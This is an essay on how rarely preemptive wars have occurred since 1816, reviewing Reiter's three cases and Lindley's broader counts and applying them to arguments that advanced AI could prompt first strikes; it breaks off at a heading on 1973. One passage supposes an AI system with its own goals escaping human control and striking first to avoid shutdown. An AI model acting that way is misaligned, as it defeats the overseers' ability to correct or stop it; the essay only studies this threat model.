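# How rare preemptive wars are, and what that implies for arguments about AI and first strikes

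## What preemptive war is and how the argument is applied to AI

A preemptive war is one that a state starts because it believes that an enemy is about to attack and that it will fare better by striking first. The usual example is the Six-Day War of June 1967, when Israel, expecting an attack by its Arab neighbours, destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground within a day. A state starts a preventive war, by contrast, to stop a rival from growing stronger when no attack is imminent.

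American nuclear strategists thought hard about preemption during the Cold War because many of them saw it as the most likely last step into nuclear war. Some writers on artificial intelligence similarly worry that advanced AI could give whoever moves first such a large advantage that rivals attack one another out of fear. But preemptive wars seem to be very rare. In a 1995 study, the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three since 1816.

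### Preemption and prevention

The political scientist Levy, in *Preventive War*, distinguishes preemptive from preventive war by the attacker's expectations and aims. A state preempts when it expects an imminent attack, within days or weeks, and strikes to gain the advantage of moving first or to deny it to the enemy. A state acts preventively when it sees its power declining relative to a rival's and uses force to halt the decline, because it fears what the stronger rival will later do or demand. According to Levy, a state that preempts does not want a war but feels it has no choice, while a state that acts preventively wants a war now because it expects that it would otherwise have to fight later on worse terms.

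A preventive attack can be small. Levy counts Israel's strikes on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007 as examples. A limited gain by a rival can be enough to motivate an attack if it takes the rival across a military threshold, most clearly the acquisition of a nuclear weapon, even if the rival is not on course to overtake the attacker.

Both of Levy's tests concern the attacker's reasons, so a war can be preemptive even if the attacker was mistaken. A government that attacks because it mistakes a neighbour's military exercise for the start of an invasion has fought a preemptive war, even if the neighbour had no plans to invade. Lawyers often require more, such as solid evidence of the coming attack, because they are deciding whether a war was justified. A study of why wars begin has to include the mistakes, since leaving them out would exclude the wars that theorists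 of preemption fear most, those that neither side wanted.

A government's public claim that an attack was coming does not show that a war was preemptive. Self-defence against an imminent attack wins more legal and diplomatic sympathy than a war to keep a rival down, so leaders have a motive to call a preventive war preemptive. The administration of George W. Bush called its 2003 invasion of Iraq preemption, but Levy treats it as preventive reasoning because American leaders justified it mainly by the prospect of an Iraqi nuclear capability. The order of events can also mislead. In Levy's account, German leaders in 1914 wanted a war to block the rise of Russia but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first, so that Germany would not be blamed. Only evidence of what leaders believed and told each other in private can settle whether a war was preemptive, and it does not always do so.

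Even good evidence can show that a war had several motives. Levy prefers to speak of a preventive *motive* for war rather than of preventive war as a type, because the type conflates cause and effect and forces the analyst to decide how strong the motive must be for a war to count. He knows of no war that the preventive motive was sufficient to cause by itself, and when he calls a war preventive, he means that this motive was its primary cause. The word "preemptive" has the same problem, which matters a good deal with so few cases, because one scholar's judgement of which fear mattered most can add a war to the list or remove it.

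### The advantage of striking first

First-strike advantage is how much better a side fares in a war if it attacks first than if its enemy does. Two air forces parked on open runways each have a large first-strike advantage, because whichever takes off first can destroy the other's planes. Submarines hidden at sea give very little. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon requires that a state be more likely to win when it attacks than when it defends. Lower costs for the attacker would not have the same effect in his analysis, because only a difference in the odds of winning can leave two states without a peace that each can trust the other to keep.

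An advantage of this kind is not by itself a reason to fight, because attacking first can be better than being attacked and still be much worse than peace. It becomes a motive only when one side believes the other may strike. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), written for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, the economist Thomas Schelling asked where that belief might come from if neither side wanted war. He looked for a model in which two rational players fall victim to their expectations of each other.

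Schelling's version of the argument in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) begins with a burglary. A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has one. The burglar would prefer to leave quietly, and the householder would be glad to let him. But the burglar may shoot first because he thinks the householder means to shoot, or because he thinks the householder expects him to shoot, and so on. Schelling observes that if even a successful surprise attack is worth less to each side than no war at all, neither has a "fundamental" reason to attack. Each may still attack in self-defence, fearing that the other is about to do the same. This reciprocal fear of surprise attack can also arise between people who are not enemies. Schelling finds the same structure among business partners who could each run off with the joint funds, and among gangsters who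 could each inform on the rest.

People who cite the burglar often leave out what Schelling did next, which was to check whether the fear really feeds on itself. He gave each player some known chance of attacking when he should not, whether through irrationality, accident or a misreading of what he wanted. Then he worked out what two calculating players would do about it. The fear did not build up by degrees. If the basic chance of attack was high enough to make one player strike in self-defence, both struck at once. If it was too low for that, both could see as much and both held back, and all the further layers of "he thinks that I think" added nothing. (Where the line falls is a matter of arithmetic and depends on how much a surprise attack would gain.)

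He did get a spiral in two other set-ups. In one, the men downstairs are nervous. Each is more likely to fire the more frightened he is, and each can see the other's fright. In the other, both sides rely on warning systems that make mistakes. A warning system can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber, and with a given budget a government can usually reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. A government that becomes more afraid of a surprise attack will tolerate more false alarms. That makes it more dangerous to its rival, which may then adjust its own system in the same direction. Mutual fear therefore grows step by step when people are frightened or equipment is fallible, whereas calm calculation leads to either a strike or restraint.

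In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, a 1991 look back at three decades of work by Cold War strategists, Jervis explains why they had particular reason to expect a nuclear war to begin with a preemptive attack. Because war would do both sides enormous harm, it is hard to see how anyone could start one for gain. The remaining possibility is that a government believes war is inevitable and that striking first is better than striking second. Even a peaceful state could then attack rationally, because it would no longer see peace as the alternative. The crisis might be about Berlin or Cuba, but the final decision to attack would be preemptive. Precautions could make things worse, since a rival that saw the other side preparing for war would prepare to strike too.

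The remedy was crisis stability, strategists' term for a situation in which neither side gains much by striking first, even when tensions are high. The surest way to achieve it is for both sides to have a secure second strike, meaning forces that can survive an attack and inflict unacceptable damage in return. Governments could make their missiles less vulnerable, and Jervis thinks this helps explain why the subject suited a theory of arms control so well.

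He also thinks the strategists overstated the importance of first-strike advantage. Their standard formula compared striking first with striking second and left out what a state expects from continued peace. That omission is harmless only if war is certain. Otherwise, a state that is content with its prospects may not attack even when the first-strike advantage is large, while a state that expects its position to get much worse may attack for a small one. Preemption and prevention are separate motives, but a government can have both at once, and pessimism about its long-term future makes it more willing to act on a fear of imminent attack.

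### The argument about AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest the gap might be as large as the one between people and frogs or fieldmice. They report that many now expect AGI within a decade, and that a few people think it already exists.

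The time between AGI and superintelligence might be short. AI systems that can do AI research could help build systems that are even better at it, and this loop, called an "intelligence explosion", could turn a modest lead into a huge one. Some writers therefore think the first state to reach superintelligence could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a term associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It means a lead large enough for the state to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position.

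*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two advantages a state might gain from AI. With AI-designed cyberweapons or drones, it might subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents stayed intact. A "strategic monopoly" would also upset the nuclear balance. It might come from sensors that reveal where submarines are, AI that locates every mobile missile launcher, or a missile defence that stops any remaining missiles. With the first two, a state could attempt a disarming first strike, an attack that destroys or disables nearly all of the enemy's means of retaliation.

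Laid out in steps, the AI first-strike argument is this:

1. Advanced AI creates a large advantage for whoever moves first.
2. Rivals know this, and each knows that the others know it.
3. Waiting is therefore dangerous, since a state that waits may lose its chance to act at all.
4. So someone strikes.

Hendrycks and colleagues come close to the third step when they write that the pursuit of an AI superweapon could tempt rivals to act "before their window closes". They go only part of the way to the fourth. They think some leaders may consider sabotage or attacks on data centres, but they expect the threat of such sabotage to deter states from seeking a monopoly, much as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear attack. They believe this arrangement could be stable if governments maintain it.

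In the first step of the argument, to "move first" can mean to attack first, as with the planes on the runway, or to build the decisive system first. In the second sense, the advantage goes to the state that wins the technology race, and the state with a reason to attack is the one that expects to lose.

The argument can also hold when both governments wrongly believe that AI has made their missiles vulnerable. Rendall and colleagues point out that worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis even if the worries were unjustified.

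The argument is much weaker between the third step and the fourth. Waiting can be dangerous, but striking can be more dangerous, especially against a nuclear power. The argument therefore has to show that a government would prefer the war it would start to the risks of waiting, and the first three steps don't show this.

### Three settings

Discussions of AI and first strikes tend to conflate three situations with different motives. One is a crisis between states whose forces rely on AI. Rendall and colleagues expect AI to shorten the time for decisions and perhaps to tempt some governments to hand launch decisions to machines, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI capabilities are also harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about who would win, and one may enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers have compromised its systems.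 An attack in these conditions by a state that thought it was about to be hit would be preemptive in Levy's sense.

In an AI race, by contrast, one state fears a system that its rival has not finished, and nobody expects an attack within weeks. If the lagging state bombs data centres or goes to war to stop the project, its motive is preventive, even if it gives the United Nations a different justification. Rendall and colleagues also call this danger preventive, and they give reasons for doubt as well as concern, including that the leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. The threat of a preventive attack could also prompt a preemptive one, if a state saw an attack coming against its data centres and tried to strike first. Levy lists whether rising powers consider "preempting the preventer" among the questions that historians have neglected.

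In the remaining situation, an AI system is itself a party to the conflict. People might fear that a system with goals of its own was about to escape their control, and the system might anticipate that they would try to shut it down. Rendall and colleagues think both sides could then have an incentive to strike first even if both preferred to cooperate, as with the burglar and the householder. They think people could stop such a system only before it reached superintelligence, so the time to act would be short.

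Nearly all the evidence comes from wars and crises between states, so it bears on the crisis and race scenarios, which also involve states. It applies to a conflict between people and an AI system only by loose analogy, because a state cannot copy itself onto other computers to survive an attack and does not depend on its enemy for electricity.

The conditions that are supposed to cause preemptive war between states have existed for a long time, but few such wars have occurred. In July 1914 European leaders held extreme views about the advantage of attacking first, but Fearon notes that they had lived at peace with the same military technology until then. Nuclear-armed rivals later went through decades of crises without a preemptive strike. If the fear of being attacked first is as powerful as the argument requires, why has it started so few wars, and would whatever restrained those governments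 also restrain governments with advanced AI?

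## How many wars have been preemptive

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (*International Security*, 1995), Dan Reiter examined how often wars begin the way Cold War strategists feared, with a crisis setting off a war between two armed rivals. He went through the wars between states since 1816, as listed by the Correlates of War project, an academic database used in much of the statistical work on war. He counted a war as preemptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked in the near future. Three wars met this definition: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in the autumn of 1950, and the Six-Day War of 1967.

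A later version of the same list has 79 wars between 1816 and 1997, each with more than a thousand battle casualties, so three preemptive wars would be just under 4 percent. This comparison is slightly off because the list doesn't count China's intervention separately. It has a single entry for the Korean War, with North Korea as the state that started it. If China's decision to join counts, the total should also include every other state that entered a war by attacking, which would make the share even smaller.

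The word "mainly" leaves room for judgement, and scholars have argued for both higher and lower counts. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, reports one argument for each. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera thinks that there have been more preemptive wars than Reiter allows, and that the few that occurred were devastating and might well be repeated. Scott Sagan's work on 1914 would lower the count, because he explains that crisis mainly by the great powers' commitments to their allies. Judging between them requires looking at what each attacker believed.

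### Germany in 1914

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary, with German encouragement, used the murder as grounds to declare war on Serbia a month later. Russia stood by Serbia and on 30 July ordered its whole army to mobilise. Germany demanded that Russia stop, and declared war on 1 August when it did not. Two days later Germany declared war on Russia's ally, France.

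The preemptive reading starts from Germany's position between France and Russia. According to RAND, German planners thought they could defeat either country alone but would have trouble fighting both at once. They planned to mobilise faster than Russia, knock out France and then move the army east. Once Russia began to mobilise, each day Germany waited left it less time to defeat France. Other powers had also planned for rapid mobilisation and attack. Betts (2003), in an essay also called *Striking First*, describes a chain in which one mobilisation compelled the rest, because a state that held back risked being attacked first or failing its allies.

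The advantage these governments saw in attacking was mostly imaginary, but for this count it matters only that they believed in it. RAND notes that nearly all the armies of the day believed the offensive was superior, although the American Civil War and the Boer War had suggested otherwise, and that they misjudged the effects of barbed wire and machine guns.

It is harder to show that Germany thought an attack was imminent. Russia needed weeks to assemble its army and could have kept it assembled without attacking. On 31 July the Tsar promised the Kaiser that Russian troops would make no provocative move while talks continued. German commanders feared starting late in a two-front war they believed was coming, which is quite different from expecting an invasion within days.

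Many historians also doubt that Russia's mobilisation was Germany's main reason for fighting. German leaders believed their position was getting worse. Russia had a vast population and growing industry, and better railways would soon let it bring its army to the border faster, while Germany's only major ally, Austria-Hungary, was in decline. Fritz Fischer, the German historian who reopened the question of responsibility for the war in the 1960s, argued that Germany used the July crisis as a pretext for a war its leaders wanted. Annika Mombauer's research on Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, supports a similar view. Moltke had told the Kaiser in December 1912 that war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better".

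In Levy's account, Germany insisted on letting Russia mobilise first, which is especially hard to reconcile with the view that the war was preemptive. A government that mainly feared the other side's mobilisation would be unlikely to wait for it.

The two readings are partly compatible. Pessimism about the long term may explain why Germany was willing to risk a war in early July, and the mobilisation timetables may explain why there was so little room for diplomacy at the end of the month. But Reiter's test classifies a war by its main motive, and the evidence about what German leaders wanted suggests that the war was more preventive than preemptive, although preemptive motives played a part in the last few days before it began.

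### China in 1950

The Korean War case on Reiter's list is China's intervention in October 1950, not the North Korean invasion of the South that began the war in June. In September, an American landing at Inchon, behind the North Korean lines, broke the invading army. In October, United Nations forces under the American general Douglas MacArthur crossed the 38th parallel into the North and advanced towards the Yalu River, the border with China. The Chinese government had warned, through the Indian ambassador in Beijing, that it would intervene if American troops crossed the parallel. Chinese soldiers began secretly crossing the Yalu on 19 October and were fighting within a week. A much larger Chinese offensive in late November drove the UN forces out of North Korea.

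According to Betts, China's leaders feared that American forces would move against China once they reached the river. He thinks they almost certainly would not have. If he is right, China was responding to a danger that did not exist, though its intervention could still have been preemptive.

It is much less clear how soon China expected an attack. On 13 October Mao Zedong explained in a telegram to his premier, Zhou Enlai, why China should fight. If the enemy reached the Yalu, he wrote, it would pin down the Chinese army in the north-east and control the electricity supply of southern Manchuria, some of which came from dams on the river. These are lasting disadvantages of having a hostile army next door, and they would have given China a reason to fight even if it thought an invasion was years away. In that case, its motive would have been closer to prevention than to preemption.

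Acting early gave China an advantage. In October the UN columns were spread out over mountainous country and did not expect to meet a Chinese army. By spring they might have been dug in along the border. China could also still use North Korean territory and what remained of the North Korean army. But the advantage came at least as much from fighting before the UN forces settled in as from striking first.

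China also wanted to save an allied communist government, and Mao had to think of his standing with Stalin, on whom he depended for weapons and aircraft. The historian Chen Jian argues that Mao also saw a war against the United States as a way to advance his revolution at home. Fear of attack could still have been a motive, and the warning about the 38th parallel suggests that China might have stayed out if the Americans had stopped there. But the other motives make it hard to say that China fought *mainly* because it expected to be attacked soon.

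RAND also distinguishes preemptive war from operational preemption, which means hitting an enemy before it can carry out a particular action in a war already under way. China's intervention is hard to place in either category. The war was four months old, but China was not yet officially a party to it, and its entry turned a nearly finished campaign into a war with a much stronger opponent. Reiter's decision to count it is reasonable, but a stricter reader could leave it out for this reason alone.

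### Israel in 1967

In mid-May 1967, President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt sent army divisions into the Sinai peninsula, on Israel's border, and told the UN peacekeepers there to leave. On 22 May he announced that he was closing the Strait of Tiran, Israel's outlet to the Red Sea, to Israeli ships. Jordan signed a defence pact with Egypt on 30 May. The Israeli cabinet voted for war on 4 June, and Israeli aircraft attacked the next morning.

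Betts considers this the only one of Reiter's three cases in which the attacker was clearly right to strike. He thinks the closure of the strait and the threats from Arab leaders were as good as circumstantial evidence of a coming attack ever gets. Israel could not safely wait to be attacked, because within its 1967 borders an Arab offensive might have cut the country into pieces. It also could not wait for long, because matching the Arab armies in numbers meant calling up reserves who were much of its workforce, and keeping them in uniform threatened the economy with collapse.

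Israel's first-strike advantage was larger and more certain than the advantage in the other two cases. Its air force had planned the operation in detail, the Egyptian aircraft were parked in the open, and whoever controlled the air over Sinai would have a great advantage on the ground.

The dispute is about whether Egypt meant to attack. American intelligence agencies told President Lyndon Johnson in late May that the Egyptian deployment looked defensive and that Israel would win a war quickly, whoever began it. Field Marshal Abdel Hakim Amer, the head of Egypt's armed forces, had prepared an offensive for the end of May, but Nasser called it off. By 2 June he was telling his officers to expect an Israeli attack within days. He seems to have hoped either to win the confrontation without a war or to let Israel take the blame for starting one.

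But whether the war counts as preemptive depends on what Israeli leaders believed, and two of them later expressed doubts. Yitzhak Rabin, the army's chief of staff in 1967, told *Le Monde* in 1968 that he did not think Nasser had wanted war, and that the two divisions sent into Sinai on 14 May would not have been enough for an offensive. Menachem Begin, who had joined the cabinet a few days before the war, said in 1982 that the Egyptian troop concentrations in Sinai did not prove that Nasser was about to attack, and that Israel had decided to attack him.

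Rabin was talking only about the early deployment, and Egypt sent many more troops in the following weeks. Begin was prime minister when he spoke and was defending his invasion of Lebanon as a justified war of choice, so it helped his case if 1967 had been a war of choice too. Still, the two remarks suggest that the Israeli leadership was less certain of an imminent attack than in the usual account.

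Israel also had reasons for war that did not depend on an Egyptian attack. Since 1957 it had said that it would treat closing the strait as grounds for war, and its generals worried that accepting the closure would encourage Egypt to go further. The cost of mobilisation also limited how long Israel could wait, even if the Egyptian army stayed where it was. The Six-Day War is the best example of a preemptive war on record, but it was only partly preemptive.

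### Counts that include preventive war

The most systematic count after Reiter's gives a far higher figure. In *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, Lindley (2006) found that between 19 and 33 percent of the 79 major wars from 1816 to 1997 were preemptive or preventive, with a best estimate of 29 percent. He wanted to inform the legal debate about preemption that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. What states usually do is one of the sources of international law, but the lawyers in that debate did not know how common preemption was.

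Lindley did not study the history of each war. He combined two existing databases. Correlates of War supplied the initiator of each war, meaning the side that made the first attack in strength. A related database of militarised disputes supplied the "revisionists", the states that wanted to overturn the existing state of affairs. He treated every other state as a status quo power, content with things as they were. If a contented state attacks a discontented one, he reasoned, it must have felt compelled to, presumably because it feared an attack or a shift in power. This gives four kinds of war:

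| Attacker | Target | Preemptive or preventive? | Wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo power | Revisionist | Almost certainly | 15 (19%) |
| Status quo power | Status quo power | Probably | 2 (3%) |
| Revisionist | Revisionist | Possibly | 9 (11%) |
| Revisionist | Status quo power | No | 53 (67%) |

The lower figure of 19 percent counts only the first row, and the upper figure of 33 percent adds the next two. To choose between them, Lindley measured the attackers' strength with an index that combines population, industry, energy use, and military spending and personnel. In the 15 clear cases, the attackers had on average 45 percent of the two sides' combined power, compared with about 70 percent for revisionists that attacked status quo powers. This fits the idea that ambitious states wait until they are strong, whereas frightened ones attack even when weak.

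Lindley then calculated what the average would be if all 11 uncertain wars were ordinary wars of ambition. Attackers in the combined group of 26 would have had about 56 percent of the power. They actually had 48 percent, which is roughly the result if fear drove eight of the 11 wars and ambition drove three. Adding those eight to the 15 wars already attributed to fear gives 23, or 29 percent of the 79 wars. Lindley calls the numbers suggestive, not definitive, and the calculation doesn't show which eight wars were driven by fear. It also depends on weakness being a sign of fear, although a weak state may attack because it is overconfident or expects help from an ally.

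Lindley acknowledges that neither database records how quickly a dispute escalated or how soon the attacker expected to be hit. This is the main limitation for counting preemptive wars, because he cannot distinguish a war begun to forestall an attack expected within days from one begun to stop a rival's rise over twenty years. His count of 23 wars combines both kinds, and his method doesn't show how many there were of each.

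The list of 15 clear cases also contains some strange entries. One is the Italo-Turkish War of 1911, in which Italy attacked the Ottoman Empire and took Libya. Few people would say that Italy was satisfied with the status quo and attacked out of fear. Another is the Vietnam War, which is included because the United States made the first attack in strength and North Vietnam wanted to change the status quo. Lindley concedes that many analysts would hesitate over Vietnam, but he kept every coding as he found it to avoid suspicion that he had chosen the results. He expects the mistakes in each direction to cancel out. If they do, the total would still be about right, but the list would not reliably show whether a particular war was preemptive.

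His results barely overlap with lists that historians have made by looking at motives. RAND gives what it describes as a consensus list of preventive wars between major powers, seven of which fall after 1816. Only one of them, Japan's attack on Russia in 1904, appears among the 15 with the same attacker. (The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 is on both lists, but RAND has Prussia taking preventive action against France, and the database has France attacking Prussia.)

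Of Reiter's three cases, only the Six-Day War is among the 15, and even that depends on the choice of database. The dispute database records the first military move of any kind, however small, so it lists Syria as the initiator. The same rule makes Poland the initiator of the Second World War. The databases treat Austria-Hungary as both the revisionist and the initiator in 1914, so the First World War counts as a war of ambition and Germany's fears are not considered. Korea appears only in the widest group, among wars between two revisionists, and the attack counted is North Korea's in June, not China's decision to intervene in October.

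Stam, Reiter and Horowitz later checked a newer version of the underlying list, which covers 95 wars up to 2007. They concluded that more than 30 percent of the wars needed a correction to at least one key item, such as who took part, who started it, who won or whether it was a war at all. They do not single out the wars that matter to Lindley, who used an older version. But his method depends entirely on who started each war and what that state wanted, so a similar error rate could move many wars to a different row of the table.

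Lindley's study is still useful evidence that frightened states start wars fairly often, if one counts fear of the distant future. It does not contradict Reiter's count of three preemptive wars, because the two scholars were counting different things.

### Longer lists

Some historians classify many more wars as preemptive. Flynn's *First Strike* presents case studies of preemptive war from Napoleonic France to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, including the American Civil War and Hitler's Germany. Quester's *Two Hundred Years of Preemption* (2007) treats preemptive and preventive wars together. It begins in 1807, when Britain attacked neutral Copenhagen for fear that Napoleon would gain control of the Danish fleet, and compares this with the British attack on Baltimore during the War of 1812.

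Neither of these British attacks would qualify under Reiter's test. Denmark was not about to attack Britain in 1807. Britain feared that France would grow stronger if it got hold of Danish ships. That attack also came nine years before Reiter's period begins. When the British attacked Baltimore in 1814, they had already been at war with the United States for two years, so the attack did not start a war.

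*Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a University of Maryland report for the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's internal think tank, is the fullest defence of a broad definition. It rejects the view that such wars are rare and suggests that people have preferred to forget them, because admitting them would give too much dignity to dictators who acted out of fear and embarrass democracies that planned to strike first. Its examples include Polish and French thinking about a war against Hitler while he was still weak, Hitler's own fear of an attack by Stalin, and a series of American presidents from James Polk to Franklin Roosevelt.

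The report also challenges the distinction between preventive and preemptive war. It argues that a careful leader will consider the possibility that if his country does not attack in this decade, its enemy will attack in the next. If preemption means responding to an attack already under way, then a rival's rearmament, or even its population growth, could count as the start of one. The report notes that two respected books describe much the same set of wars, but one calls them all preventive and the other calls them all preemptive. It suggests that people insist on the distinction mainly for moral reasons, to excuse leaders who had no choice and blame those who did.

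This is a plausible description of how leaders think. German generals in 1914 probably did not separate their fear of the next week from their fear of the next decade. But if population growth can count as an attack under way, nearly any war against a growing neighbour is preemptive, and the word no longer refers specifically to the reciprocal fear that worried Schelling and the nuclear strategists. The Office of Net Assessment report itself mentions one way to distinguish preemptive from preventive situations. Both sides may see an advantage in attacking at the same moment in a preemptive situation, while only one side does in a preventive one.

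That test sorts the cases quite well. Egypt and Israel could each have gained from striking first in June 1967. In 1914, Germany thought its chances were better than they would be later, while Russia had good reason to delay the war because its military reforms were due to finish around 1917.

The broad lists contain some cases that a narrow count could miss. The Office of Net Assessment report, for example, mentions how the Second World War came to Scandinavia. Germany invaded neutral Norway in April 1940 partly because it expected British forces to get there first. The fear was well founded and time was short, since Britain was laying mines in Norwegian waters and had troops ready to land. Whether the invasion belongs on the list depends on whether one counts attacks that spread an existing war to a new country. If China's entry into the Korean War counts, it is hard to see why Norway should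 be excluded on principle, though Germany feared a British landing there and not an attack by Norway. Stam and colleagues offer a way to break large wars into their component wars. A new count on that basis might find a few more cases of this kind, but it would also add many ordinary invasions to the total.

### Recent wars called preemptive

Since Reiter wrote, governments have used the word "preemptive" more freely. The best-known case is the American-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003. The Bush administration argued in its national security strategy of September 2002 that the old idea of an imminent threat, an enemy visibly gathering its forces, had to change to fit terrorists and hostile states with weapons of mass destruction. According to RAND, the new part was the claim that American security might require attacks on threats that were not yet imminent, since everyone had always understood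 that the United States might preempt an imminent attack.

The invasion of Iraq fails both of Levy's tests, the expectation of an imminent attack and the wish to move first. In his State of the Union address two months earlier, President Bush had rejected the view that the United States should wait until the threat was imminent, which suggests he did not think it was. American forces then assembled in the Gulf in full view, and on 17 March Bush gave Saddam Hussein 48 hours to leave the country. A government that fears being struck first does not usually give its enemy such warning. Betts calls the administration's use of the word "preemptive" sloppy or disingenuous, and RAND also classes the war as preventive.

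Troop movements should not be the only evidence of imminence, because an attack could come with no visible preparation, say from a smuggled weapon, and a government that waited for signs of mobilisation could never preempt it. This makes the argument for calling the Iraq war preemptive better than the administration's critics usually allow. The war still was not preemptive, because the administration's case did not rest on a belief that such an attack was coming within weeks.

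The war did include some preemption in RAND's operational sense. Allied aircraft attacked Iraqi communications to stop the leadership from ordering missile or chemical strikes. Many recent uses of the word have this narrower meaning. On 25 August 2024 Israeli jets carried out what Israel called a preemptive strike, hitting rocket launchers in southern Lebanon shortly before the armed group Hezbollah was due to fire a large salvo. There was little doubt that an attack was imminent, since Hezbollah fired more than 300 rockets and drones the same morning. But the two sides had been exchanging fire since October 2023, and the strike did not start a war.

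Vladimir Putin called Russia's invasion of Ukraine a preemptive response to aggression in his Victory Day speech of May 2022. On the first day of the invasion, he had said that a clash with hostile forces was only a matter of time, and had talked about NATO expansion and the possibility of a Ukrainian nuclear weapon. Taken at face value, those are reasons for a preventive war, but his claim that Ukraine was not a real nation suggests that he had other aims. Israel also called its attack on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 preemptive, though the attack resembles the earlier Israeli strikes that Levy counts as preventive.

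### Where the counts agree

The disagreements about Reiter's three cases look like this:

| Attack | Reiter | Lindley's 15 clear cases | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1914 | Preemptive | Not included | German leaders may have wanted a war to stop Russia's rise |
| China, 1950 | Preemptive | Not included | China may have feared a lasting threat on its border more than an early attack |
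| Israel, 1967 | Preemptive | Included | Israeli leaders may not have been sure that Egypt would attack |

Only the Six-Day War remains if every dispute is resolved sceptically, and even that case carries some reservations. A more generous count would include all three wars and might add Norway, and perhaps a few others from Van Evera or from a new count of component wars. Even six cases would be less than 8 percent of the 79 wars, and the share would be smaller if the total included every attack that widened a war. The higher figures come from dropping the requirement that the attacker expected to be hit soon, or from accepting the attacker's own description of its actions.

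Preemptive war is rare whether or not one accepts Reiter's particular judgements, although the exact number depends on them. How much anyone can infer from so few cases is a separate problem. The disputes over these judgements also make preventive motives look more important. In the two weakest cases, 1914 and 1950, the attacker was worried about what a rival would be able to do later, and that worry might have been enough to make it fight even if it had not expected to be attacked.

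## The view that the record counts against AI first-strike arguments

Reiter found three preemptive wars since 1816. There should have been far more if war started whenever armed rivals in a crisis doubted each other's intentions and believed that attacking first gave an advantage.

The argument about AI relies on much the same conditions. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, for instance, applies Fearon's theory of why rational states fight and finds a significant risk of preemptive war in the period before one state develops superintelligence. By Levy's definitions, though, a war to stop a rival from finishing such a system would be preventive. People who think the historical record counts against this kind of argument start from the base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. They argue that plausible reasoning about fear and first-strike advantage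 has led people to predict wars that mostly did not happen, so a similar new argument needs unusually good evidence.

The base rate looks even lower if one counts crises instead of wars. The International Crisis Behavior project, an academic database, lists more than 450 international crises since the end of the First World War, and only two of Reiter's three preemptive wars fall in that period. The comparison is rough, because many of those crises involved no fear of a surprise attack. A low base rate is a much better guide to the future if something explains it and the explanation would still apply to states with advanced AI.

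### Why leaders hold back

A simple calculation shows how sure a leader must be that the enemy will attack before a preemptive attack makes sense. Let S be the harm from a war in which the enemy strikes first and F the harm from a war that the leader starts, both measured against continued peace. Let p be the probability that the enemy will attack if the leader waits. Attacking is better only if F is less than p × S, which means p must be greater than F/S. If S is 100 and F is 80, the leader needs to be more than 80 percent sure. Even if striking first halved the harm, the leader would need to be more than 50 percent sure.

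Leaders do not make this comparison with numbers, but each factor that scholars cite to explain restraint either gives leaders more to lose by striking first or makes an enemy attack less likely.

Reiter and Levy both emphasise the political damage a government suffers when it is seen as the aggressor. If it fires first, it may lose foreign aid and allies, and its own public may be less willing to support a war that their country seems to have started. Betts doubts that international law itself adds much to this damage. He knows of no government that decided it needed to go to war and then held back because the war would be illegal. The damage therefore depends on how much a state needs other people's help. It is greater for a small country that buys its weapons from a democracy than for a great power that can fight alone.

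Betts thinks preemption is rare because preparations for attack and defence look so similar. A rival that calls up its reserves may be about to invade, or it may fear being attacked itself. He argues that preemption is right if a government has fully reliable intelligence that an attack is coming and striking first would reduce the damage, but that these conditions are seldom met. Because starting a war does certain harm to prevent an attack that is only probable, he puts the burden of proof on those who want to strike.

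Schelling's burglar example shows that the same uncertainty can also lead someone to attack. The householder shoots because he cannot be sure that the burglar will leave quietly. The calculation above allows for both outcomes. If a country could survive the first blow and fight on, F is close to S, and a leader who is unsure should wait. If the first blow would finish the country, but the country could prevent it by striking first with little harm to itself, F is a small fraction of S, and even a modest suspicion could justify attacking. Uncertainty therefore favors restraint most reliably when the first blow would not be decisive.

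Doubt about whether a strike would work also keeps F high, because a failed strike brings on the war it was meant to win. Arquilla argues in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (2026) that strategic air power failed again in the recent war on Iran, even with the help of AI. But doubt restrains only the leaders who feel it, and leaders do not always doubt as much as they should. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* describes many attackers who expected new technology to bring a quick victory, including Germany in 1914, the United States in Iraq in 2003 and Russia in Ukraine in 2022. It warns that AI could encourage the same belief, for example by seeming to offer a way to kill an enemy's leaders at the start of a war.

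The danger may also pass if a government waits. Betts's examples are of preventive war, but the same reasoning applies to preemption. In the early 1950s some American officials and generals wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it grew stronger, and Stalin died within a few years. In the 1960s others considered destroying China's nuclear facilities, and in the early 1970s President Richard Nixon turned China into a tacit ally. In each case, an attack would have killed a great many people to remove a threat that mostly went away without one.

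Betts accepts that some missed chances were real losses. If American forces had found the Japanese aircraft carriers on their way to Pearl Harbor in 1941, he thinks it would have been reasonable to attack them. He considers France's failure to expel German troops from the Rhineland in 1936 the best case for preventive war, though he thinks that even the fall of Hitler might have left Germany powerful and resentful. But he does not think examples like Pearl Harbor justify a general policy of striking first, because in other crises the same policy might have led to a catastrophe on the scale of 1914 or worse. In the subtitle of his essay, he describes the history of such decisions as one of "thankfully lost opportunities".

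### Israel in October 1973

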